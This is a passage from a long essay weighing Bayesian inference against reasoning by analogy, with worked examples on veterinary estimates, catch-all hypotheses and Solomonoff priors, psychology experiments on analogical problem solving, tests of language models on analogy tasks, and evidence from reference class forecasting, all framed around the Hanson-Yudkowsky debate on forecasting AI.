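A Bayesian can explain why connected matches deserve more weight, but only after someone has supplied the relations and the mechanisms that might underlie them. The person who raised the question of reduction in a 2008 comment on *Abstraction, Not Analogy* saw this as the main difference between the two kinds of reasoning. They thought Bayesian reasoning was perfectly accurate but worked only in "narrow, precisely defined domains", whereas analogy was inexact but let people move between fields.

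A Bayesian can learn from loosely similar cases, contrary to what the commenter thought, but the commenter was mostly right that Bayes' theorem doesn't generate new ideas.

### Learning from distant cases

Suppose the vet has now treated two goats and wants to estimate goats' average recovery time in days. In both goats and sheep, recovery times have a variance of 16, so a typical animal is about four days from its species' average. If she averages the two goats' times, her expected squared error is 16 ÷ 2, or 8.

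She also has records of forty treated sheep. With this many animals, chance differences between them add only 16 ÷ 40, or 0.4, to the expected squared error. But sheep may recover faster or slower than goats. Let v be the variance of the difference between the two species' averages. The sheep's average then has an expected squared error of 0.4 + v as an estimate for goats, so the sheep are the better guide if v is below 7.6.

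The vet can also combine the two groups, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its expected squared error. If v is 4, the goats get 35% of the weight and the sheep 65%. The error of the combined estimate is

1 ÷ (1/8 + 1/4.4) ≈ 2.8

If her goats took nine days on average and the sheep took six, she would estimate about seven days for goats in general.

| v, the variance between species | Error using two goats | Error using forty sheep | Error using both |
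|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 7.6 | 8 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 8 | 25.4 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 8 | 100.4 | 7.4 |

The less alike the species are, the less weight the vet gives the sheep, until she relies almost entirely on her goats. She has made the commenter's trade-off between accuracy and scope using ordinary Bayesian inference.

The model in *Analogy as Nonparametric Bayesian Inference over Relational Systems* does something similar for whole systems of relations. Its opening example is a hunter-gatherer in a newly discovered valley who has to guess how the plants and animals there interact. He makes a prediction from each environment he remembers and averages the results:

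P(interaction | observations) = Σ P(interaction | observations, past environment) × P(past environment | observations)

The last term measures the relevance of a past environment, which grows if that environment explains what he has already seen in the new valley. The model sorts the things in the new valley into classes from the old valleys by how they interact, so things in the same class needn't look alike. This is Bayesian inference from one setting to another. But until he has seen something in the new valley, the relevance of each past environment is its prior probability.

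The vet has a similar problem with v. If she assumes v is 4 when it is 100, her expected squared error is about 43, and she would have done far better to ignore the sheep. She could estimate v from how much recovery times differ between other species, such as cattle and camels, but she would have to assume that goats and sheep differ by about as much.

Forecasters of an unprecedented event have no equivalent of the goats, so they have to rely on distant cases alone and can't estimate v from the data. Much of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about the size of v, though they never put it this way. Suppose we knew from past economic eras that the next doubling time should be two weeks, and the only doubt was whether AI is like those eras. If we think AI will typically differ from them by a factor of two, a 95% range runs from half a week to eight weeks. With a typical factor of thirty,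 it runs from about 20 minutes to 35 years. Hanson's 2005 proposal to count how often people had been right about events they called unprecedented was in effect an attempt to estimate v from other predictions. It would work only for someone willing to treat AI as exchangeable with the events in those predictions.

### When a prior breaks down

In *Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework*, the economists Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2011) model an agent who relies on analogies when precise reasoning fails. Each year she predicts whether the price of oil will rise. She divides weight among a set of conjectures. A Bayesian conjecture specifies everything that will happen in every year. An analogy specifies much less, for example that the price will move as it did in 1991 because the conflict in the Middle East looks similar. She discards any conjecture that events contradict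 and chooses the prediction with the most weight among those that remain.

Suppose she gives 99% of the weight to complete histories and 1% to analogies and general rules. Then something happens that had a one-in-a-thousand chance under her histories. The histories keep about 0.1% of the original weight. If half the weight on analogies and rules bears on the new situation, that half now outweighs the histories five to one. Gilboa and colleagues mention the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which someone might have predicted the stock market's behaviour from what it did after Pearl Harbor.

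This partly supports the commenter, but a Bayesian could reply that the agent had a bad prior that left too little room for surprises. Gilboa and colleagues themselves say that a Bayesian will base her prior on analogies with past cases. In their terms, she counts as Bayesian if she can put everything she knows into a prior at the start and only update it afterwards.

They also consider someone who had never imagined terrorists flying airliners into buildings, and who gives the idea some weight only after it happens. They prove that for any set of weights that changes as events unfold, some fixed set leads to the same predictions. So an outside observer could describe this person as if she had given the idea some weight all along, but she couldn't have written that weight down in advance because she hadn't thought of the idea.

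### Hypotheses nobody has stated

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. This result has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in 3,000 if it is careless. If she started with equal priors, she should now consider carelessness more than three million times as probable as care.

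Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. Suppose she decides that contamination should have had a prior of 1%, with the rest split equally between the two kitchens. After the five tests, the probability of contamination is then 98%. Her earlier calculation contained no mistake, but it had made her nearly certain of the wrong hypothesis.

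She could have used the theorem to see that something was wrong, because the evidence was very improbable on both of her hypotheses, but the theorem gave her no reason to suspect the strips. Strictly, she can't even use it to add that idea later, because a hypothesis outside her original list has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero.

The usual remedy, which the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed in 1970, is a catch-all, a hypothesis that all the others on the list are false. When the inspector thinks of the strips, she moves some probability from the catch-all to the new hypothesis. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's version, the ratios between the probabilities of her old hypotheses stay the same. But nobody can say how probable five positive tests are if "something else" is going on. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave the probability of the catch-all unspecified,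 so the inspector can compare the hypotheses she has stated but can't say how probable any of them is overall.

Giving new hypotheses credit for old evidence is also risky, because people can always invent one that fits. For example, the inspector could have suspected a saboteur who infected exactly those five dishes. Normally, if the true hypothesis is on a Bayesian's list, the Bayesian's predictions are guaranteed to agree with it eventually. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, and offers a revised method that keeps a version of it.

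Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the standard theory. Her example is someone who thinks a wrapped book must be a novel or poems, and then realises it might be short stories. Critics say a Bayesian can describe this only with a catch-all hypothesis, whose probability nobody has a rational way to choose. De Canson rejects this objection. On her view, "neither a novel nor poems" was already one of the possibilities, and the person has learned to divide it further. This may be the right description, but Bayes' theorem still doesn't determine where to make the division.

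The probability assigned to the catch-all matters when people argue by elimination. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* treats such arguments as probabilistic, with some probability on each available theory and the rest on the catch-all. Suppose three theories have 30% each and the catch-all has 10%. Evidence then rules out two theories and is equally likely under the third and the catch-all. The third theory rises to 75%. If the theories had started at 10% each, with 70% on the catch-all, the same evidence would raise the third theory to only 12.5%.

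The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists should usually expect to be missing serious alternatives to their theories. Darwin, Galton and Weismann, for example, each proposed a theory of heredity without thinking of rivals that fitted the evidence of the time and that later scientists took seriously. Stanford was in effect taking an outside view, with past theorists as the reference class, so his critics can reply that today's science is different. In the AI dispute, Yudkowsky similarly overlooked the route to powerful AI through more computing power.

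### Listing every hypothesis in advance

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every hypothesis a computer could express. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program k bits long gets a weight of 2^(−k), so each extra bit halves the weight. A learner using this prior discards programs whose output contradicts the data and predicts from the rest. It would never face the inspector's problem, because its hypotheses would have included contaminated strips from the start.

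We can prove that this learner makes few mistakes if some fairly short program generates the data. Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces a string of ones and zeros. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−1000) and keeps all of it because its predictions are always right. Whenever the learner gives the correct next digit a probability below one half, more than half of the remaining weight disappears. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−1000), so this happens fewer than 1,000 times, however long the string is.

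That result is strong for someone who has to predict a million digits, but much weaker for someone predicting a single event such as the arrival of advanced AI, because that event could be one of the mistakes. A defender could answer that the learner would have been watching the rest of the world for a long time and might have made most of its mistakes already.

But nobody can carry out the procedure. Some programs run forever without producing another digit, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can identify them all. A computer can approximate the weights by running more programs for longer, but nobody can calculate how close the approximation is. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and when there is little data, the choice of language can determine the forecast.

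So nothing in principle stops Bayesian inference from covering ideas that no person has had yet. But in practice, people can search only a tiny part of Solomonoff's list, and they need some way to decide where to look.

### Analogy as a guide to the search

In *Deep Analogical Inference as the Origin of Hypotheses* (2018), Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues suggest that people find new hypotheses through chains of analogies. They imagine a man in a noisy pub who sees a friend across the room form a triangle with her fingertips. The triangle looks like a roof, which suggests a house, so she may be telling him that she is going home. It also looks like a wizard's hat, so if she enjoys role-playing games, she may be inviting him to one.

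They describe each step with Gentner's structure-mapping theory. The man matches the gesture with something he knows, copies over an inference, and then matches the enriched description with something else. Analogy produces the possible explanations, and a separate process, which could be Bayesian inference, chooses the best one.

However, Blokpoel and colleagues' theory includes every chain of analogies that a person's knowledge allows. The man couldn't think of a role-playing game if he had never heard of one, but Blokpoel and colleagues admit that the list of chains could still be infinite and that they can't yet explain how anyone gets through it in a reasonable time. Solomonoff's prior has a similar difficulty. They hope that further constraints will make the search manageable, but those constraints would have to explain why the man thinks of a house and not of a beak or a space shuttle.

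The biologist Salvador Luria described a real discovery of this kind in his autobiography. In 1943 he was trying to explain why a few bacteria survive when a virus attacks a culture. Either contact with the virus made them resistant, or they had already mutated by chance. He didn't know how to distinguish the two until he watched a colleague play a slot machine at a faculty dance. The machine usually paid nothing and occasionally a jackpot, and Luria realised that chance mutations should follow the same pattern.

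A bacterium that mutates ten divisions before the end of an experiment leaves about a thousand resistant descendants, while one that mutates at the last division leaves one. So if mutation causes resistance, a few cultures should contain huge numbers of survivors and most should contain few or none. If contact with the virus causes it, the numbers should be much more even, with a variance roughly equal to their average. Luria grew many separate cultures and found jackpots, meaning cultures with huge numbers of survivors. He and Max Delbrück published the result that year.

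Luria was already considering both hypotheses before the dance, but he lacked a likelihood because he hadn't worked out what the mutation hypothesis predicted. Bayes' theorem takes likelihoods as given, but people have to derive them, and Luria saw how to do that from the slot machine. The experiments on bacteria then provided all the justification, so readers could judge the result without knowing about the dance.

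The story depends on Luria's memory, and people tend to remember the analogies that worked. It also doesn't show that analogy was the only way to make the discovery, since a statistician could have derived the jackpots from the mutation hypothesis alone. But it is good evidence that an analogy can contribute to research even if it adds nothing to the final argument.

### The claim that all reasoning is analogy

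The commenter also argues that all valid reasoning is analogy because we must map new concepts onto old ones. This argument doesn't apply to calculations with concepts we already have, such as the driver's multiplication. Two of its six steps are also doubtful.

People can build new concepts by definition, which counts against the claim that we can understand new concepts only by mapping them onto old ones. For example, a child who understands division can learn that a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is evenly divisible only by 1 and itself, without needing to notice that primes resemble anything.

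The other step stretches the word "analogy" further, to cover any mapping of similarities, even if no one infers anything from it. Someone who recognises an animal as a goat has used a similarity, but she hasn't argued from analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense, because she hasn't inferred a further similarity.

A defender could say, with some truth, that applying any rule means recognising the cases it covers, and that this always involves likeness. A commenter on *the correct use of analogy* noticed that people who list failed analogies to discredit a new one are arguing by analogy themselves. But if recognising a goat counts as analogy, then the vet's careful inference and the salesman's trick are both analogies, and we still have to work out why the vet's is better.

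The commenter's own list of types of analogy suggests a narrower claim. The commenter distinguished similarity in how things appear, in how they act or what people use them for, and in what concepts mean. The commenter hypothesized that the kind based on how things act is entirely equivalent to causal modelling and Bayesian inference, and that the kind based on meaning amounts to creating and merging categories. If both hypotheses are right, analogy has a role of its own only in forming concepts, and forecasts must be justified by Bayesian and causal inference.

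## Experiments on how analogies are drawn

The commenter's hypotheses are partly about how people think, which psychologists have studied experimentally since about 1980. Most of their experiments bear on the process claim, that people who draw an analogy are doing Bayesian or causal inference. Some also bear on discovery, because they measure how often an analogy gives people an idea they would otherwise have missed. The experiments can't show whether the idea is justified, because that depends on facts about the target.

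### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

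Before attempting the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are full of mines that a large force would set off. He divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive at the same time.

In one experiment, 47 students read this story and learned that it might contain a hint. Of these, 76% proposed converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8% of 50 students who had read no story. Another 45 students read a version in which the general divides his army the same way to put on an impressive parade, and 49% of them proposed converging rays. The general's reason for dividing the army therefore mattered, as a structural or causal account would predict, but the parade version still had more than half of the original story's effect.

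These students knew they were supposed to use the story. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised it along with two unrelated stories, for what they were told was a memory test, and then tried the puzzle. Eleven of the 12 who got a hint to use the stories solved it. Only three of the 15 without a hint did, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that just one of the three had noticed the analogy. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, and every student recalled that the roads spread out from the fortress. The students without a hint had the knowledge they needed, but most didn't think to use it.

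Gick and Holyoak also tested whether people notice an analogy more easily when they are already stuck on a problem. The table shows when students found the solution:

| Order of tasks | Students | Before any story | After the story, without a hint | After a hint | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress story, then puzzle | 17 | – | 41% | 35% | 24% |
| Puzzle, fortress story, puzzle again | 20 | 10% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
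| Puzzle, unrelated story, puzzle again | 10 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Being stuck made no difference here. But Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve a puzzle did better after coming across an analogous cue, even without being told it was relevant. Luria's case is closer to this, because he already had his problem about bacteria when he watched the slot machine.

The groups were small, but the main pattern has held up. Pedone (2001) summarises Gick and Holyoak's experiments from 1980 and 1983. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, about 30% solve it after a story from a very different field, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint helped significantly.

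It is harder to find out what people do once they start using the story. Some students who thought aloud matched the two situations in detail, comparing the mines with the damage to healthy tissue. Others went straight to adapting the general's solution. One said he had been thinking about an advertisement for a company that repairs expensive light bulbs by aiming lasers at the broken filament from several angles. He also saw the parallel with the fortress, so Gick and Holyoak couldn't tell which analogy had given him the answer.

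The story also narrowed the range of solutions people proposed. Among students given no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who had read about the fortress. Not counting converging rays, students without a story offered an average of 2.1 proposals, and those who had read about the fortress offered 1.2. Some of them may have stopped looking once they had a good answer. But anyone who thinks about AI through a single historical comparison has reason to ask whether it has led them to overlook other possibilities.

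People also carry over solutions that don't work. In another experiment, 45 students invented their own plans for the general before trying the tumour puzzle. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, ten later suggested spreading the rays out over time. Only three of the other 21 did. The idea fails because the healthy tissue in front of the tumour receives every dose that the tumour does. Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea that came to mind, so the students may not have thought this one would work.

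Both the good and the bad proposal copy something the general could do. The good one works because weak rays from several directions add up only where they cross, a fact about rays that people can't learn from soldiers. The experiments therefore support the view that analogies help people find ideas, while causal knowledge about the target justifies those ideas.

### Learning from two stories

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, looked for ways to help people notice the analogy. Having students summarise a single story, or giving them the underlying principle in words or as a diagram, helped little. Students did better when they read two analogous stories and described what the stories had in common. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), the better these descriptions were, the more often students solved the tumour puzzle.

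Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) say the best-established way to help people apply what they learn to cases that look different is to have them compare examples while learning. Comparing examples makes their shared relations stand out. This gives some experimental support to Gentner's conjecture that people learn general laws through analogies, although they may not need the cases once they have the law.

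### Recall and judgement

Gick and Holyoak's students often failed to recall a useful story, but the experiments used too few stories to show what kind of similarity brings a case to mind. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, used many more. In one, a hunter shoots at Karla, an old hawk, with featherless arrows and misses. She realises he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

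In their second experiment, 36 students read 20 stories like this one, mixed with 12 others. A week later they read 20 new stories and wrote down any earlier story each one reminded them of. The new stories all contained events similar to those in the originals, but differed in whether they also had similar characters or the same plot. Another 20 people rated each match from 1 to 5 for soundness, meaning how well they could predict one story from the other.

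| New story | Version of Karla's story | Recalled the original | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar characters, same plot | An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who promises never to attack eagles again | 56% | 4.4 |
| Similar characters, different plot | An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who later shoots her with a bolt that carries them | 53% | 2.7 |
| Different characters, same plot | A country sells computers to a hostile neighbour, which promises never to attack again | 12% | 4.2 |
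| Different characters, different plot | A country sells a supercomputer to its neighbour, which later attacks with missiles guided by such computers | 9% | 2.6 |

People tended to recall an earlier story when its characters resembled those in the new one, but they trusted the comparison when the two stories shared a plot. Across all the pairs of stories, how often people recalled a story was practically uncorrelated with how sound the match was. The size of the gap in recall varied between experiments. In the first, 30 students at MIT recalled 78% of the stories that had similar characters but a different plot, and 44% of those that had only the plot in common.

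To check whether the students had simply forgotten the plots, the researchers had another 27 students read the original stories and, a week later, choose between pairs of new ones. When both new stories had similar characters to the original, students picked the one with the original plot 82% of the time, so they must have remembered the plots. When both had different characters, students picked the right one only 55% of the time, close to chance, because a story with different characters rarely reminded them of the original plot.

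The experiments suggest that even an impartial person who builds a reference class from memory will tend to remember cases that look like the target. Yudkowsky worried in 2005 about a different bias, that people would remember the cases that suited their conclusion. Searching memory by resemblance is reasonable when things that look alike usually work alike, as two hatchbacks do, but it is less useful when nothing looks much like the target. Knowledge helps with the next stage, judging the cases remembered. In a 1988 study by Laura Novick, expert mathematicians were much better than novices at discarding unsuitable problems they had been reminded of.

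The soundness ratings also fit structure-mapping. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus ran the Structure-Mapping Engine on nine sets of stories, and in every set it scored the new story with the same plot higher than the one with only similar characters. The differences between its scores correlated at 0.73 with the differences between people's ratings. This is good evidence about which similarities people care about, though nine sets is a small sample. It doesn't show whether people respond to structure or to causation, because the plots were largely chains of causes.

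A high soundness rating also doesn't mean that the prediction would be true. Someone who reasons from Karla's success might expect a country that sells computers to a hostile neighbour to be safe. It is safe in one of the invented stories, but in another the neighbour attacks anyway. To predict a real case, we would need to know something about the neighbour.

### Analogies outside the experiments

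One objection to these experiments is that students in a laboratory have little reason to search their memories for hawks and generals. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar instead recorded scientists at work in four molecular biology laboratories. *How Scientists Think* (1997) reports 99 analogies in 16 laboratory meetings, or about six per meeting. Of these, 40 drew on the same organism, 57 on another organism, and only two on something outside biology. The scientists used those two to explain something, not to form a hypothesis or design an experiment.

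Luria's slot machine is therefore probably not typical of how biologists get ideas. They more often reason like the vet, from one animal to another, where they already know much about which differences matter. But Dunbar's count doesn't measure how important each analogy was. A single distant analogy might matter more than dozens of others, and recordings of a few meetings could easily miss it.

People do use distant analogies in politics. Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar (2001) collected more than 200 analogies from newspaper coverage of Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence, and about three-quarters had sources outside politics, such as family life or sport. The writers were trying to persuade readers and could choose a source to fit a conclusion they had already reached, whereas the students in the memory experiments had to find a match for an unfamiliar story.

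This makes it harder to interpret the comparisons in the AI dispute. Hanson and Yudkowsky both chose distant sources and described what they thought the sources shared with AI, so neither relied only on surface similarity. But people find deep comparisons more easily when they already know what the comparisons should show. A reader can't tell from a comparison alone whether its author used it to reach the conclusion or found it afterwards.

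### Removing a preventive cause

Structural similarity and causal knowledge usually favour the same analogies, so an experiment that separates them is especially useful. Hee Seung Lee and Keith Holyoak published one in 2008. They used generative causes, which make things happen, and preventive causes, which stop things from happening, as Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010) define them.

To illustrate their design with cars, suppose that in the source car, town driving and towing both wear out the clutch, while regular adjustment protects it. The clutch has failed. We then consider three other cars. Suppose that town driving alone would cause a failure 60% of the time, that towing alone would do the same, that the two act independently, and that adjustment prevents half of all failures. With both generative causes present and no adjustment, the chance of failure is

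1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84

Adjustment halves this to 0.42. The last column of the table gives the order in which Lee and Holyoak's participants ranked cases of each type:

| Known features of the target | Similarity to the source | Chance of failure in the example | People's confidence in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, towing, adjustment | Highest | 42% | Middle |
| Town driving, towing | Middle | 84% | Highest |
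| Town driving, adjustment | Lowest | 30% | Lowest |

When Lee and Holyoak removed the preventive cause from the target, people judged the target less similar to the source but became more confident that the effect would occur. Someone who relied on overall similarity would have become less confident. When they removed a generative cause instead, both similarity and confidence fell, as a causal model predicts. The participants must have considered whether each shared feature helped cause the effect or prevent it.

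Colhoun and Gentner (2009) replied that structure-mapping could explain the inferences. On their account, people first use the analogy to carry causal relations, such as "towing wears out the clutch", into the target. They then use ordinary causal reasoning to work out what those relations imply about the effect. When Colhoun and Gentner looked at inferences about the relations themselves, more similar targets did support stronger inferences.

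In *Outsourcing the Inference Evaluation in Causal Analogies* (2009), the same two researchers replicated Lee and Holyoak's result and simulated it by adding a simple causal step after the mapping. A later paper, *Analogical Inferences in Causal Systems*, also argues that theories of analogy can explain, without a new model of inference, how people reason about systems with both kinds of cause.

This defence is reasonable, because the Structure-Mapping Engine's designers never claimed that its scores were probabilities. But anyone who makes this defence grants much of the case for causal reduction. If a separate causal step determines how confident people are in the conclusion, the mapping only supplies the relations that step uses.

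In a later paper, Lee and Holyoak reported that removing a preventive cause can either raise or lower confidence. It can lower confidence when people have trouble mapping the source to the target, that is, matching their features. For example, if we don't know what a car's unfamiliar components do, a part that clearly protects the clutch may help us identify the others. Lee and Holyoak concluded that people use causal relations both to find the mapping and to draw conclusions from it.

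The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether to call the causal step part of the analogy. Both accept that people match the two situations and that causal knowledge affects what they conclude, so the process claim is at best half right. Lee, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu have also developed a Bayesian theory that accounts for the pattern. However, the order of three ratings is weak evidence that people compute probabilities, because a simpler rule, that people are more confident when there are fewer obstacles, would predict the effect of removing a preventive cause just as well.

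### Language models

Large language models provide a different kind of test, because they learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text and nobody programs them with rules for matching relations. If they can draw analogies, a system can acquire the ability through statistical training, without built-in structure-mapping rules.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) compared university students with OpenAI's GPT-3. The problems included grids of digits modelled on a well-known intelligence test, strings of letters, and stories from Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus's experiments. GPT-3 matched or beat the students on most types of problem, but the students did better on the stories. The stories might have been in GPT-3's training data, since they had been in print for decades, but Webb and his colleagues wrote the digit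 problems themselves.

Hofstadter popularized letter-string puzzles. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. A model that had seen enough similar text might get this right without any general concept of "next".

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) tested this by altering the alphabet. Suppose it begins "x y l k w b f z". If "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", then "k w b f" should change to "k w b z", because the rule is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it in the new alphabet. Someone using the ordinary alphabet would answer "k w b g". People still did well with altered alphabets, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked people's robust, general ability to draw analogies.

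Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which these models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run computer code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did. This weakens the argument that models failed the task because they can't draw analogies. It doesn't show that the model reasons as people do, since people solved the problems without writing code, though they could look back at the printed alphabet.

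In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Lewis and Mitchell varied other features of the tests. Moving the blank in a grid of digits hurt the models' performance much more than people's. On the stories, the order of the possible answers affected the models' choices but not people's. A reasoner who had matched the plots would choose the same answer in any order, so these models were probably relying on something else at least part of the time. But developers have since released several generations of much more capable models, and failures by GPT-4 and its predecessors don't show what current systems can do.

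*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yukang Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks inside models, including a version of Meta's Llama 3, to study how they reach their answers, which can't be determined from scores alone. The researchers used simple patterns such as ABA, in which the first and third items match, whatever the items are. Some components in the early layers represented each item by its role in the pattern. Components in later layers predicted which role came next, and components after those retrieved the item that filled it. When the researchers changed the activity of these components, the model's answers changed as they would if the components worked this way.

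ABA is far simpler than a comparison between economies, so this is only a small part of what an analogy requires. Still, it suggests that statistical learning and role matching may be compatible explanations. Training on text alone can produce a system that separates the roles in a pattern from the things that fill them, which is a first step towards the mapping Gentner described.

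## The record of forecasts made by comparison

Researchers have collected forecasts made by analogy about student assignments, railways and labour disputes, and can check how often they came true. Experiments on how people draw analogies can't show this. Forecasters in these fields had past cases much closer to the target than any Hanson or Yudkowsky had for AI. Historians of technology have also looked for sudden leaps like the one Yudkowsky expected, and enough time has passed to check some of his and Hanson's own forecasts.

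### Students and their deadlines

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. The students also gave a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and more than half missed even that date. The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late.

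In a later study, students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they planned to do the work, which is the inside view, and only 7% were about past assignments.

Buehler and his colleagues then tested whether recalling past experience would make predictions more accurate. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described a plausible way that could happen.

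| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Students who linked the past to the present were no longer too optimistic on average, and guessed too late about as often as too early. But their individual predictions were just as far off as everyone else's. The improvement helps a university planning for hundreds of students, but it doesn't help much with any particular student.

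The students would not have done better by copying their records either. They said they usually finished about 1.3 days before a deadline. The average deadline was about ten and a half days away, so a forecast based purely on the outside view would have been roughly nine days. They took less than seven, perhaps because a one-hour exercise is easier to fit in than most coursework. That forecast would have been too long by more than the students' own predictions were too short.

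Recalling the past made little difference by itself. When people miss a deadline, they tend to blame something temporary, such as a visit from relatives, so they don't expect another delay. The students' predictions became more cautious only when they also had to imagine how the same thing could happen this time. Even then, those who usually finished close to a deadline didn't predict noticeably later finishes than the others. The exercise seems to have made students more cautious in general without getting them to base their predictions on their own records.

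Each student compared a short assignment with others they had done, so the cases were very similar. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view in this setting. In an essay also called *Planning Fallacy*, he advised people whose project is broadly similar to earlier ones to ask how long those took and to ignore whatever seems special about their own.

### Railways, bridges and roads

Yudkowsky accepted a curriculum team as a good case for the outside view. Kahneman, whose work Hanson cited in 2005, was a member of that team. Its members privately estimated that they needed between 18 and 30 more months. One of them, an expert on curricula, was then asked about comparable teams and recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had known about the other teams when he made his own short estimate, but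 hadn't thought to use that knowledge.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes a routine way to do this, called reference class forecasting. The planner finds a group of past projects large enough for statistics but similar enough to compare, works out how their costs differed from the estimates, and places the new project in that distribution. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8%, and roads 20.4%. A planner whose engineers price a tram line at £100 million would therefore expect it to cost about £145 million, without knowing what will go wrong.

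These overruns are weaker evidence against the inside view than they look. Flyvbjerg thinks some planners are honestly optimistic but that others understate costs on purpose to get their projects approved. If an engineer calculates the true cost and a politician publishes half of it, the overrun is not evidence against the engineer's method.

Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 107 major projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5%. The share of British projects finished within budget was 12% above the target, compared with 17% below it in the United States, which had not adopted the method.

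This is good evidence that the method reduces overruns, but it doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate in every sense. Officials had destroyed the records of the older British projects, so Park took the earlier average from a government review. A bigger budget is also harder to exceed. Critics add that managers tend to spend the extra money, which would make the forecast partly self-fulfilling. Much as in the student experiment, the clearest gain is that the average error moved close to zero. In a recent review, *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues still treat the method's validity and limits as open questions.

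Engineers build a new tram line with much the same materials and techniques as earlier ones, and similar committees approve the money. Flyvbjerg expects the method to help most with projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology. He says it may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the record, and that suitable past cases are harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Advanced AI would be an unfamiliar technology, and the outcome Yudkowsky feared would be more extreme than any precedent.

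### Decisions in conflicts

The AI dispute has more in common with forecasts of how a conflict will end, because people have to decide for themselves which past conflicts are similar. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) studied eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a confrontation between two countries over water. They disguised the details and asked experts to pick the actual outcome from a list of three to six.

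Some experts just gave their judgement. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, scored each for similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which of the possible outcomes it matched. The researchers then took the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. For the takeover, for example, one expert listed a bank takeover (8 out of 10), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The forecast was therefore a sale at about the price first offered, as in the bank takeover.

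| Basis of the forecast | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Expert listed only one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Expert listed two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Comparison helped here, most of all when the expert knew several similar cases and had direct experience of the best one. Even so, the most successful group got two in five forecasts wrong. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and those who could list several analogies may have been better forecasters anyway. The sample of eight conflicts was also small.

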